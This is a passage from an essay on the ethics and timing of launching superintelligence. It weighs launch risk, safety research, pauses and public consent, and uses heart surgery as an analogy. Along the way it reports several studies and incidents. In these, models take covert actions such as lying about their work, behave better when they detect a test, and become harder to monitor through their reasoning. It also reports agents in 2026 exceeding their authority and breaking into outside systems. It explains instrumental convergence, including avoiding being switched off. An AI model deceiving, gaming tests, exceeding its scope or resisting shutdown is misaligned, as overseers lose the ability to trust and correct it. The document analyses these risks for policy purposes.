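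The prognosis without treatment is easier to measure, at least for individuals. Death records show how long people live without superintelligence and are far better evidence than Barnard's guess of 30 days, but no comparable records exist for civilizations.

A launch would therefore be more like Washkansky's operation than a modern bypass. Barnard could not give Washkansky a measured risk either. The gamble was still reasonable for a man in his condition, and if it failed, other patients could benefit from what his doctors had learned.

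Heart surgeons learned a great deal from failures, which nobody could do if a launch of superintelligence killed everyone. Of the 166 people who received hearts from 1968 to 1970, 136 died within a year. Barnard operated on his second patient, Philip Blaiberg, less than two weeks after Washkansky's death, using a slightly different incision to protect the new heart's natural pacemaker. Blaiberg lived for 19 months, and his autopsy revealed a form of artery disease in transplanted hearts that doctors had not seen before. In 1973 another patient died in the operating theatre because his donor heart did not work properly, and someone asked Barnard why he could not have put the old one back. Barnard then developed an operation that left the patient's own heart in place beside the new one, and his team performed it 49 times between 1974 and 1983.

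A gradual launch, which Bostrom considers possible, could provide some of what is missing. Developers could release a system to a few users, record how often it failed, and withdraw it if the failures were serious. Power stations and hospitals could keep their older controls working in case the AI went wrong, as Barnard kept the patient's old heart beating.

But a thousand copies of one AI provide weaker evidence of safety than a thousand patients do. Patients differ, so the survival of 100 of them is evidence about the next. Copies of the same AI share the same flaws, and if a flaw appears only when the AI has a chance to seize power, all the copies might behave well until that chance arises.

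Tests on weaker systems can also miss the danger that matters. Before 1967 Barnard practised on dogs, but he mainly wanted to perfect his surgical technique and made little attempt to keep them alive afterwards. Washkansky's autopsy showed that the stitching was faultless. Washkansky died because his doctors could not tell an infection from rejection, and operating on dogs that died soon after surgery could not have prepared them for that problem.

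A small release also limits the harm only if the AI stays under control. Washkansky's operation risked only his own life, but a superintelligence that escaped during a trial with a thousand users could kill people who had never used it. Gradual deployment is therefore most useful while the systems are still too weak to do that, provided their dangerous faults show up early, in failures people can survive.

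## Is AI becoming safer, and can the launch be postponed?

Applying Bostrom's timing model to the real world requires knowing today's launch risk and how fast it is falling. Estimates of the launch risk come from opinion surveys, and nobody has measured whether the risk is falling or how fast.

### Estimates of the launch risk

The largest survey of AI researchers is three years old. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those they invited, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The survey asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and different respondents got different versions of the question.

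| Version of the question | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 5% | 16% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19% |

Losing control of AI is only one way it could bring about this outcome, so the last figures should not be higher than the first. Perhaps mentioning loss of control made disaster easier to imagine. The difference between 5% and 10% may come from wording alone, but it can change the best launch date. With 10% safety progress and realistic death rates, those who consider only people alive today should launch at once if the risk is 5%, but wait two or three years if it is 10%.

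The answers also varied widely within each group. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. The forecasting tournament's medians for extinction caused by AI were lower, at 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods.

Some of this disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 study and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. This idea is central to the case that superintelligence would be dangerous. Experts who have never encountered it can hardly have weighed it, though knowing it doesn't make someone right about the risk.

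Respondents to these surveys estimated the chance that AI would ever cause a catastrophe, given the precautions they expected people to take, rather than launch risk in Bostrom's sense. A researcher could believe that launching superintelligence today would kill everyone and still answer 5%, because she expects governments to prevent a launch until it is safe. Another might also answer 5% but think there is only a 50% chance that anyone will ever build superintelligence. If he thinks only superintelligence could cause the catastrophe, he puts the launch risk at 10%. The 2023 questions also covered disempowerment, which people might survive.

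The risk of a launch can't be measured, because there have been no launches. Companies can measure how often their present systems misbehave, but that frequency isn't the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) perform ten million tasks a day and exceed their instructions in one of every 10,000. That would be 1,000 failures a day. If better training cut the failure rate by 90% while use grew twentyfold, there would be 2,000 a day. The harm from these failures would depend on what the agents were able to do.

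### Is safety research making progress?

Researchers have greatly reduced some kinds of misbehaviour. In a 2025 study, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. They measured how often the models took "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or lying about their work. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other.

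The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a large improvement in defences against misuse between two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a method that reliably defeated the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to find one for the second. They still succeeded, as they had with every system they had tested.

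AI may also speed up safety research. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of automated researchers that worked on mitigating alignment failures, which occur when a model acts against its makers' intentions. If such systems can do useful safety work, safety research could accelerate as AI improves. But companies can also use them to build more powerful models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI.

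Other evidence suggests that dangerous behaviour is becoming harder to detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Schoen and colleagues also found that, after the training, their models more often mentioned that they might be in a test, and that believing this made them behave better. Some of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may therefore reflect better recognition of tests rather than greater honesty.

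Developers have also partly lost one of their best ways to check on a model, reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In 2025, researchers from several leading companies described this as a fragile opportunity that changes in training could destroy. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced public model, had become harder to monitor.

In 2026, AI agents from several companies exceeded their authority, in some cases by breaking into outside computer systems. OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. Although the test results are worrying, the decision to shelve the release is encouraging because it shows that the company was willing to act on a test, as Bostrom's testing model assumes.

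The laboratory results shouldn't be turned into a yearly rate of safety progress. The British comparison amounts to a fortyfold improvement in six months. If launch risk fell at that pace, it would drop by more than 99.9% a year, and the problem would soon be over. But the test measured how long experts take to misuse a model, which has little to do with whether a superintelligence would pursue its own aims.

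Launch risk could rise even while every measure of good behaviour improved, because AI systems are also becoming more powerful. Amodei gave this as a reason for slowing down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as those in one of the summer's incidents could be able to take over much of the internet. Bostrom's basic model leaves this out, because in it the operation stays the same while the patient waits for a better surgeon.

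Informed guesses about safety progress differ widely. McAleese guesses that the risk falls by one percentage point a year from a starting level of 50%, which is a relative fall of about 2% a year. Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment. He gave no figure, but if "greatly" means halving the risk in two years, the risk would fall by 29% a year. With a 20% launch risk and Bostrom's other assumptions, the lower rate favours launching today and the higher one favours waiting about three years.

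### Is the surgeon disinterested?

The developers know most about the danger, because they have the unreleased models and internal test results. They would also profit from a launch. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Eleven days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote of AI's risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He argued that AI is not a throw of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on how carefully people build it.

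The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that carelessness makes the danger worse, but doubted Amodei's claim that good management and moderate caution could make it acceptably small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts this claim more than he argues for it, and said Amodei has to believe it because nothing else could justify his company's strategy. A surgeon whose hospital depends on an operation may be right that it is safe, but a sensible patient would want to see the evidence.

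Money may not be the main source of bias. Häggström thought Amodei was probably motivated more by glory and ambition, and worried that Bostrom's paper would encourage him to proceed at full speed. Amodei's call in September for a slower pace is some evidence against that. But a slowdown that binds every company would put the leading companies at little disadvantage, so a delay that a company imposes on itself would be stronger evidence.

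Amodei defends building advanced AI by arguing that a careful company can start a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that rivals then become more interested in those practices. He admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting method but thinks the trade-off is bad, because Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence, and he considers the safety standards it encourages them to adopt far too low.

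Competition can also lead sincere people to hurry. Suppose a developer believes that its own launch would carry a 15% risk and its rival's would carry 25%. It could cut its own risk to 8% by waiting two years, but it expects the rival to launch first if it waits, so launching now appears to save lives. If the rival believes the same about itself, both will hurry, although they can't both be the safer developer.

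Having several developers also means the least worried one may decide for everybody. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Suppose the true launch risk is 30%, and five developers each launch if their own estimate is below 20%. Their estimates are correct on average, with independent errors of typically ten percentage points. Each developer has a 16% chance of launching by mistake, but there is a 58% chance that at least one of the five does. If they had to act on the average of their estimates, the chance of a mistaken launch would be about 1%. Real developers read the same research and probably make many of the same errors, so averaging would help them less.

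Outside evaluators could correct part of the bias. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which bank supervisors sometimes have in banks, and it has since begun working with them. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that the evaluators would be free to publish their findings, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. This is better than relying on the surgeon's word, but an evaluator who finds a serious danger can only report it unless a law gives someone the power to stop the launch.

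### How a pause could go wrong

Even a developer who wanted to wait might make things worse by trying. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Badly designed rules could burden useful products without reducing the real danger. A ban with an exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes, where fewer people could examine it.

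A pause in training might also let unused progress build up, which Bostrom calls an overhang. If engineers kept making faster chips and better algorithms, the first companies to resume could advance very suddenly, and society would have no time to get used to the intermediate systems. In the surgery analogy, this would be like forbidding surgeons to operate for five years and then giving them a much more powerful instrument that none of them had practised with.

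He also fears that a pause might never end. Governments could build a powerful apparatus to enforce it, or a short moratorium could become permanent, so that the patient never has the operation.

One reader on LessWrong dismissed most of the list as straw men and argued that pausing too early might have been a real danger in 2023 but had become an unlikely one by 2026. Amodei similarly thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from bacteria. He says today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

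The list also gives no probabilities, so it can't show that the dangers of pausing outweigh the reduction in launch risk. Several of the dangers also exist without a pause. Military programmes, rivalry between countries and public hostility to AI could all grow while companies keep developing AI rapidly. Bostrom himself mentions that an unsuccessful campaign for a pause might do some good, for instance by making governments more willing to fund safety research as a milder alternative.

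### Who could pause?

Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new law or enforcement agency, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he also says that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a matter of months. In his own models, the best pause after AGI arrives is often longer than a year. The pause he favours is therefore probably too short, unless competitors agree to stop as well.

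A government could impose a longer moratorium on everyone within its borders. Bostrom thinks this would increase the risk of bureaucracy, military takeover of the research and a ban that outlasts its purpose. He thinks a moratorium would be less likely to become permanent if officials designed it for practical reasons than if it grew out of a popular movement against AI. A government could instead let developers proceed once they met a safety standard. Bostrom considers this better in theory, but doubts that anyone could write the standard precisely enough.

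An international prohibition could last longest and would leave the fewest places for the work to continue, but it would also be the hardest to undo. Loose enforcement would favour countries that cheated or never joined, while strict enforcement might require something close to a world police state. Bostrom sees more promise in limited agreements. For example, if the United States and China were equally advanced in AI, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

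### The delays of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might outpace people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools a slowdown would need, but they did not call for a slowdown itself. One signatory cautioned that a slowdown would work only if it were international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

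ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that by mid-September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that development should slow. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month, and later said that the pause had hurt its competitive position. Anthropic's Amodei wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common limits, but such agreements between competitors may break antitrust law without government help.

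On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its security and alignment work wasn't ready. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

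Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving over 100 more, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The table compares Anthropic's measures with longer ones that Amodei and others have proposed.

| Measure | Length | What it would delay | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks | Pretraining of its next model | The company |
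| Anthropic's trial waiting period | 14 days for each new leading model | Use of the model to improve its successors | The company |
| Amodei's proposed law | About 60 to 90 days for each major advance | Use of the model to improve its successors | A government agency, which could extend the wait |
| Amodei's hope for a coordinated slowdown | A year or two | The arrival of critical capabilities | Companies and governments |
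| Chips that cannot train new models | About ten years | Training of new leading models | Controls on chip production |

Under fairly modest assumptions, even a six-week delay would save more lives in expectation than it would lose. If the launch risk is 20% and safety research lowers it by 10% a year, six weeks of research would remove about a quarter of a percentage point. That is equivalent to saving about 19 million lives, while about 7 million people would die during the delay. This assumes that the launch itself moves back by six weeks. Anthropic's delay may not achieve that, since smaller-scale research is continuing and a competitor could launch first.

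Amodei proposes the waiting periods to prevent AI from improving itself repeatedly before people have time to examine the results. Even if training a new model took no time, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year. A 14-day wait would allow 26, so Anthropic's voluntary version is more useful for testing the idea than for slowing development.

On the same day, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for restricting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This resembles choosing a smaller operation instead of postponing a large one. It could reduce the launch risk without making the sick wait, if a limited system could still cure their diseases. But companies would have to agree on how to measure the limit, and each would gain by going slightly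 beyond it. In the same statement, Altman and Brockman praised commercial competition for driving progress and preventing the concentration of power.

Governments have done less than the companies have asked. The White House reached a voluntary agreement with the largest developers that encourages outside evaluation, and the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, but neither measure delays the launch of advanced AI. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reported in November that both countries had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. Lotz noted that power was about to shift in Washington and that demands for new restrictions were growing, so the American position may change.

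One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. Satellite photographs can reveal a missile silo, but not whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Amodei still considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He does not think this rules out slowing down, and Mowshowitz agrees that America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

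The chip proposal is meant to solve the problem of verification. In October, more than two dozen researchers suggested that manufacturers stop making chips that can train leading models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Few companies control the crucial steps of chip production, so governments would have fewer places to watch. People could keep using the AI they already have. The plan would also reduce Bostrom's overhang, because new training hardware would not accumulate during the pause, although algorithms could still improve. Someone would still have to monitor or retire the training chips already in data centres.

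About 620 million people now alive would die during a ten-year pause. If the launch risk is 20% today, the pause would improve the average person's chance of reaching a much longer life only if it brought that risk below about 13%. The risk would have to fall by about 4% a year, which is slower than in most of the examples Bostrom considers. But he expects safety research to go fastest when researchers can study the system they intend to launch, and nobody would be allowed to train that system during this pause.

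## Who may consent to an operation on everyone?

A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling adult just because the odds favor surgery. A 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia and a gangrenous foot refused an amputation below the knee, though a surgeon thought he had only about a 15% chance of surviving without it. In 1993 an English judge found that the man understood the choice despite his delusions, and forbade the hospital to amputate without his written consent. He survived with milder treatment, though the ruling didn't depend on his survival.

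### What doctors have to ask

Before an operation, a doctor must tell the patient what it involves, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are, including no treatment. The patient must have capacity, which means being able to understand this information, weigh it and communicate a decision. The choice must also be voluntary, and the patient can change his mind at any time before the anaesthetic.

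The rules for people who can't decide for themselves vary somewhat between countries. Parents generally decide for young children, but courts can overrule them, and have ordered blood transfusions for children whose parents refused on religious grounds. Older children who understand the treatment get more say. If an adult can no longer decide, doctors follow any earlier refusal that applies, and otherwise consider what the patient would have wanted or what would be best for them. In an emergency, doctors may treat an unconscious person without asking anyone.

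People who decide for others often misjudge what those others want. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which the people who might have had to decide for them underestimated how much the patients wanted to go on living.

A launch of superintelligence could not meet the medical standard for informed consent. Nobody can disclose the risk accurately, because informed estimates range from under 1% to near certainty. About three people in ten are under 18 and generally too young to consent for themselves. People who refused would still face the same danger as everyone else.

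Surgery on conjoined twins is a closer parallel to building superintelligence than a bypass is. Ladan and Laleh Bijani, 29-year-old Iranian sisters joined at the head, chose to be separated in 2003. Doctors had warned them that the operation might kill them, and both died. The surgeons needed both sisters' consent, so either could have prevented the operation by refusing. The same rule for superintelligence would give each of eight billion people a veto over building it.

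### Häggström's majority

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family whose taxi reaches a drawbridge as it starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would say no. The driver at least asks the passengers, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked almost none of the people whose lives his company's models may put at risk.

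The taxi example makes the choice too easy, because saving five minutes is a trivial benefit. Häggström acknowledges that AI could do far more good, but thinks developers have a stronger duty of restraint than the driver because more lives are at risk and there are no reliable risk estimates. A supporter of the surgery analogy would say that the passengers are already ill and on their way to hospital, so the time saved matters.

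Häggström doesn't think medical consent can simply extend to large engineering projects. Giving everyone a veto would block almost every project that affects many people and stop the technological progress that has made the world richer. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that any weaker arrangement shouldn't be called "informed consent", because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks developers would need this consent even if their plans succeeded, because success would transform work and most of society.

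In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström said that requiring everyone's agreement would be "a bit much", even for him, but that it was reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He complained that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent at all, and saw this as a sign of elitism.

The consent of a solid majority of the world's population is harder to get than it sounds. If only adults vote, about 71% of them would have to agree for supporters to make up half of humanity, and about 86% for supporters to make up three-fifths. Many countries also have no free elections in which people could give or refuse consent.

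The principle also has a gap, because a majority's permission is not consent in the medical sense. Three patients on a ward can't outvote a fourth and have him operated on. A majority's permission is closer to the authority that lets a government build a nuclear power station near people who voted against it. That authority usually has limits on what the majority may do to the rest, and probably no constitution would let 60% of voters accept a one-in-five chance of death on behalf of the other 40%. But if no majority is large enough to authorize that risk, the minority's refusal decides for everyone.

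Consent to one release also wouldn't cover the next. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest extinction risk a person would accept for AI's possible benefits. Aaronson put his own at 2%. If each new leading model carried a separate 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. People would therefore need to set a limit on the total risk, and someone would have to add up the risk from each release.

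### Who speaks for the people who die waiting?

Kulveit's complaint that the surgery analogy replaces the patient with a utilitarian planner applies more to Bostrom's models than to the analogy. A heart patient can refuse surgery even if it would give him the longest life expectancy, whereas the models define the best launch date as the one that gives the most years. Bostrom replied to Kulveit that the real decision will probably come from processes that are neither ideal nor especially legitimate, so it may be more useful to ask how people could influence them.

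Häggström doubts that most people, if asked, would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. A planner could reply that people misunderstand their own interests, but Häggström calls this paternalism, and he objects to a paternalist who offers radical life extension along with a 95% chance of killing everyone.

The planner's best reply is that a delay also happens without everyone's consent. About 62 million people die each year, and some of them would want the launch now. Requiring consent for launching but not for waiting ignores the harm that a delay does to them.

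Readers on LessWrong disagreed about whether the two harms are comparable. One pointed out that a cancer patient can sue the factory that poisoned him, but not the scientist who retired a year before she would have found the cure. A defender of Bostrom replied that a law holding back AI is more like pointing a gun at a surgeon to stop an operation. That is plainly wrong if the operation endangers only a willing patient. But if the operation had a 20% chance of killing everyone else in the hospital, the other patients could fairly ask someone to stop it. A dying person has a strong claim to help, but that claim doesn't normally include the right to risk other people's lives without asking them.

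Courts have occasionally allowed dangerous surgery on people who could not consent. In 2000, English judges let surgeons separate baby conjoined twins against their parents' wishes, knowing that the operation would kill the weaker girl, because both would otherwise have died within months. The stronger girl survived. The twins had no safer option to wait for, and independent judges made the decision after hearing both sides. Advanced AI is different because most people now alive have decades left, the risk of launching it may fall with time, and the companies that want to launch it are still largely judging the danger themselves.

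### Patients with different prognoses

The table applies Bostrom's formula for the waiting threshold, with safety progress of 10% a year, to people with different amounts of life left. The last two columns give the best wait if the launch risk starts at 20%. In his formula, a person's chance of dying is the same every year. The last column instead uses a chance that doubles every eight years, as it roughly does for adults.

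| Years left | Waiting threshold | Best wait, constant death rate | Best wait, rising death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | None | None |
| 10 | 48% | None | None |
| 20 | 32% | None | 4 years |
| 40 | 19% | 8 months | 14 years |
| 60 | 13% | 4 years | 25 years |

At any launch risk between 13% and 48%, someone with ten years left should want to launch now and someone with sixty years left should want to wait. The conflict is worse with realistic ageing. A healthy young woman with sixty years left is very unlikely to die in the next decade, so she can wait until the risk falls to about 1.5%. The person with ten years left has about a 5% chance of dying in the next year, not 10%. His threshold for launching now is about 31%, so he still has no reason to wait if the risk is 20%.

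A vote would lead to a later launch than a planner who maximises average life expectancy would choose. In this example, the planner would wait about nine years. If people voted only to maximise their own life expectancy, the median adult, who is in her early forties, would choose to wait about 12 years. If children could vote too, the median person would be about 31 and would choose to wait about 17 years. Excluding children brings the launch forward by about five years, although they have the most years to lose.

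Poverty makes less difference than age in Bostrom's basic formula. Suppose someone has 40 years left, and life after the launch would be ten times as good as his present life. If he doesn't discount the future, his waiting threshold rises only from 18.6% to 19.1%. With a 3% discount rate, it rises from 15% to 32%, because an impatient person minds waiting for a better life. So the claim that poor or miserable people should want an early launch depends mostly on how impatient they are.

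Illness matters more, but sick people don't always want what you would expect from their prognosis. In *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me*, the economist James D. Miller describes the stroke he had at 57. It was caused by a cluster of fragile blood vessels deep in his brain, where surgery would be extremely dangerous. Without treatment, his risk of another stroke is a few percent a year. Radiation might reduce that risk over several years, or might fail. He is inclined to wait, partly because AI may soon make much safer treatment possible and partly because a risky treatment now would be pointless if AI kills everyone.

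Miller is thus a real patient who hopes for a better surgeon and expects that surgeon to be an AI. He still opposes rapid AI progress because he thinks a superintelligence that doesn't share human values would probably cause extinction or something worse, and he doesn't think his own illness is a reason to endanger everyone else.

### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain, and many of them can't wait for better odds.

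Giving extra weight to the badly off shortens the best wait before launch if being close to death counts as being badly off. People over sixty are about a seventh of the world's population but suffer roughly two-thirds of the deaths. If the launch risk is 20%, safety progress is 10% a year and each year's population decides afresh, giving people over sixty double weight would shorten the best wait from about 11 years to about 7.

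The effect can reverse if a short life, rather than an approaching death, makes someone badly off. Bostrom considers a ranking by total lifespan and concludes that in rich countries it would still tend to favour older people. He assumes that life expectancy will keep rising at recent rates, so that today's children will live to a greater age than today's eighty-year-olds. But at current death rates, a newborn in a rich country can expect to live to about 80, while someone who is already 80 can expect to live to about 89. Since gains in life expectancy have slowed, children may well have the shorter lives, and priority would then go to them, the people who should want to wait.

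He also judges who is badly off by how people would fare without a launch. A prioritarian, who gives priority to the worst off, could instead look at how people fare after it. If the launch fails, a five-year-old dies at five and an eighty-year-old dies at eighty. The child has had less life, so the prioritarian should give her death more weight.

People in at least some poor countries have more years left on average than people in rich ones, contrary to Bostrom's claim that poor countries' younger populations narrow the gap in remaining life but don't close it. His own rough method, life expectancy at birth minus median age, gives about 36 years for Japan (85 minus 49) and 48 for Ethiopia (67 minus 19). People in such poor countries therefore have more reason to wait. They may still have reason to gamble on escaping poverty, but only if they can expect a fair share of the benefits.

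### Is seventy years enough?

Bostrom accepts that the "full cup" view, on which life past about seventy adds little, would make the best launch date significantly later. Success would be worth less, and young people would count as worse off because they might never reach seventy. A failed launch would also take years that matter from the young, while the old would have little left to lose.

This view greatly lowers the break-even risk. A typical 31-year-old can expect to live about 36 of the 39 years before she turns seventy. If later years count for nothing and life gets no better, a successful launch would add only two or three years that matter, so her break-even risk would be about 6% instead of 97%. If life became twice as good, the break-even risk would be about 53%.

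Bostrom sees no reason why life should lose its value at seventy if medicine restored old people's health and their friends survived too. That argument is persuasive against a planner who wants to impose on everyone the view that seventy good years are enough. But someone who holds that view about his own life isn't making a mistake that a doctor has the right to correct.

A LessWrong commenter raised this problem for societies as well. Many people, religious or not, distrust the pursuit of immortality and might find a world transformed by superintelligence almost as repellent as humanity's end. He asked whether the analysis should use the preferences of people who want radical life extension or those of the many who don't. People who disliked the treatment could presumably refuse it after a successful launch, but they couldn't opt out of the launch's risk or the changes to the world around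 them.

### Do relatives cancel out?

Bostrom's claim that concern for older and younger relatives comes to "roughly a wash" holds only if young and old care about each other equally. Many parents would accept a large risk to protect a child, but few would want the child to take the same risk for them. If people generally care more about their descendants than about their parents and grandparents, the interests of the young get extra weight and the best launch date moves later. Bostrom finds a slight shift in this direction for prioritarians. Giving more weight to the wishes of the old also gives more weight to what they want for their younger relatives.

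### What people say they want

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% of adults surveyed from 17 to 23 February said "too quickly" and 2% said "too slowly". The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a similar result from an AP-NORC poll published in October, in which 64% said "too fast" and 8% said "too slow".

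People are cautious when asked about superintelligence itself. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a poll of about 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, 64% wanted developers either to wait for scientific agreement that superhuman AI was safe and controllable or never to build it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said "never", so roughly half of the 64% would accept superintelligence if scientists agreed that it was safe. The institute campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, so its results are worth checking against other polls.

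Poll answers depend heavily on the choices offered. In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that would temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. The question combined two policies, so someone who wanted only the pause might still have said yes. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, mandatory safety standards beat every alternative whenever people had to choose between policies.

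CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, also found that most people wanted to slow AI but very few wanted to stop it completely. Many of the people in Bostrom's models similarly prefer a delay, but not a permanent one. Those surveyed hoped for medical discoveries and thought the United States had to compete with China.

The age differences partly fit his prediction that young people should be more willing to wait. The AP-NORC poll found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 or older. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll from October 2026 in which 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and older. But CBS News found that views were only loosely related to age and more closely related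 to fears about jobs. And only 8% of the public complained that AI was too slow, a share that should have been far higher if older people thought mainly of their own survival.

Evidence on radical life extension is older and weaker. In 2013, the Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults whether they would choose treatments to slow ageing and live to at least 120. 38% said they would and 56% said they would not, though 68% thought most other people would want to. But in a 2016 online survey of 1,000 Americans by Yaniv Donner and colleagues, most wanted to live to at least 120 if good health was guaranteed. This supports Bostrom's suspicion that people who decline extra years are often trying to avoid frailty. However, 120 years is far short of 1,400, and neither survey measured what risk of death people would accept in return for a longer life.

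### Could a poll count as consent?

A patient consents to a particular operation after hearing about its risks. The people in these polls gave opinions about AI in general, often without knowing much about it, and their answers did not commit them to anything. They were also all American, and Americans are about 4% of the world's population.

Polls are better evidence that consent is missing than that it has been given. A surgeon needs a patient's informed consent to operate, but a simple refusal is enough to stop her. If most people say that developers should wait until superintelligence is safe, a developer can't claim that the public has accepted a 20% launch risk, even if many respondents have never thought about ageing research. The polls don't provide a mandate for a permanent halt either, because support for one depends so much on how the question is worded.

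A 2025 public statement, whose signatories ranged from Prince Harry to Steve Bannon, called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement on safety and "strong public buy-in", Transformer reports. The second condition is an attempt to require consent, but the statement doesn't say how anyone would measure buy-in or which public it means. A referendum on a specific launch, with a published estimate of the risk and independent critics to dispute it, would come closer to informed consent than any poll. It would still leave out children, and much of the world couldn't take part without the cooperation of governments that don't hold free votes.

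### People who are not yet born

About 130 million babies are born each year. If the launch took place in 20 years, more than two billion of the people it put at risk would have been born between now and then. Most of them will exist unless a catastrophe happens first, unlike the merely possible people of the far future. A plan that counts only people alive today gives them no weight, although they would face the same operation as everyone else.

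In medicine, a patient who can't yet speak for themselves is given someone to protect their interests, and irreversible decisions are postponed if they can safely wait until the patient can take part. Applied to AI, this rule favours delay as long as waiting makes the launch safer and the other dangers to civilization stay low. After a delay, a later generation could still choose to launch, but nobody could undo a launch that killed everyone. A permanent ban enforced by a world police state would also take away that generation's choice, so the same rule is a reason to prefer a pause that people can later end.
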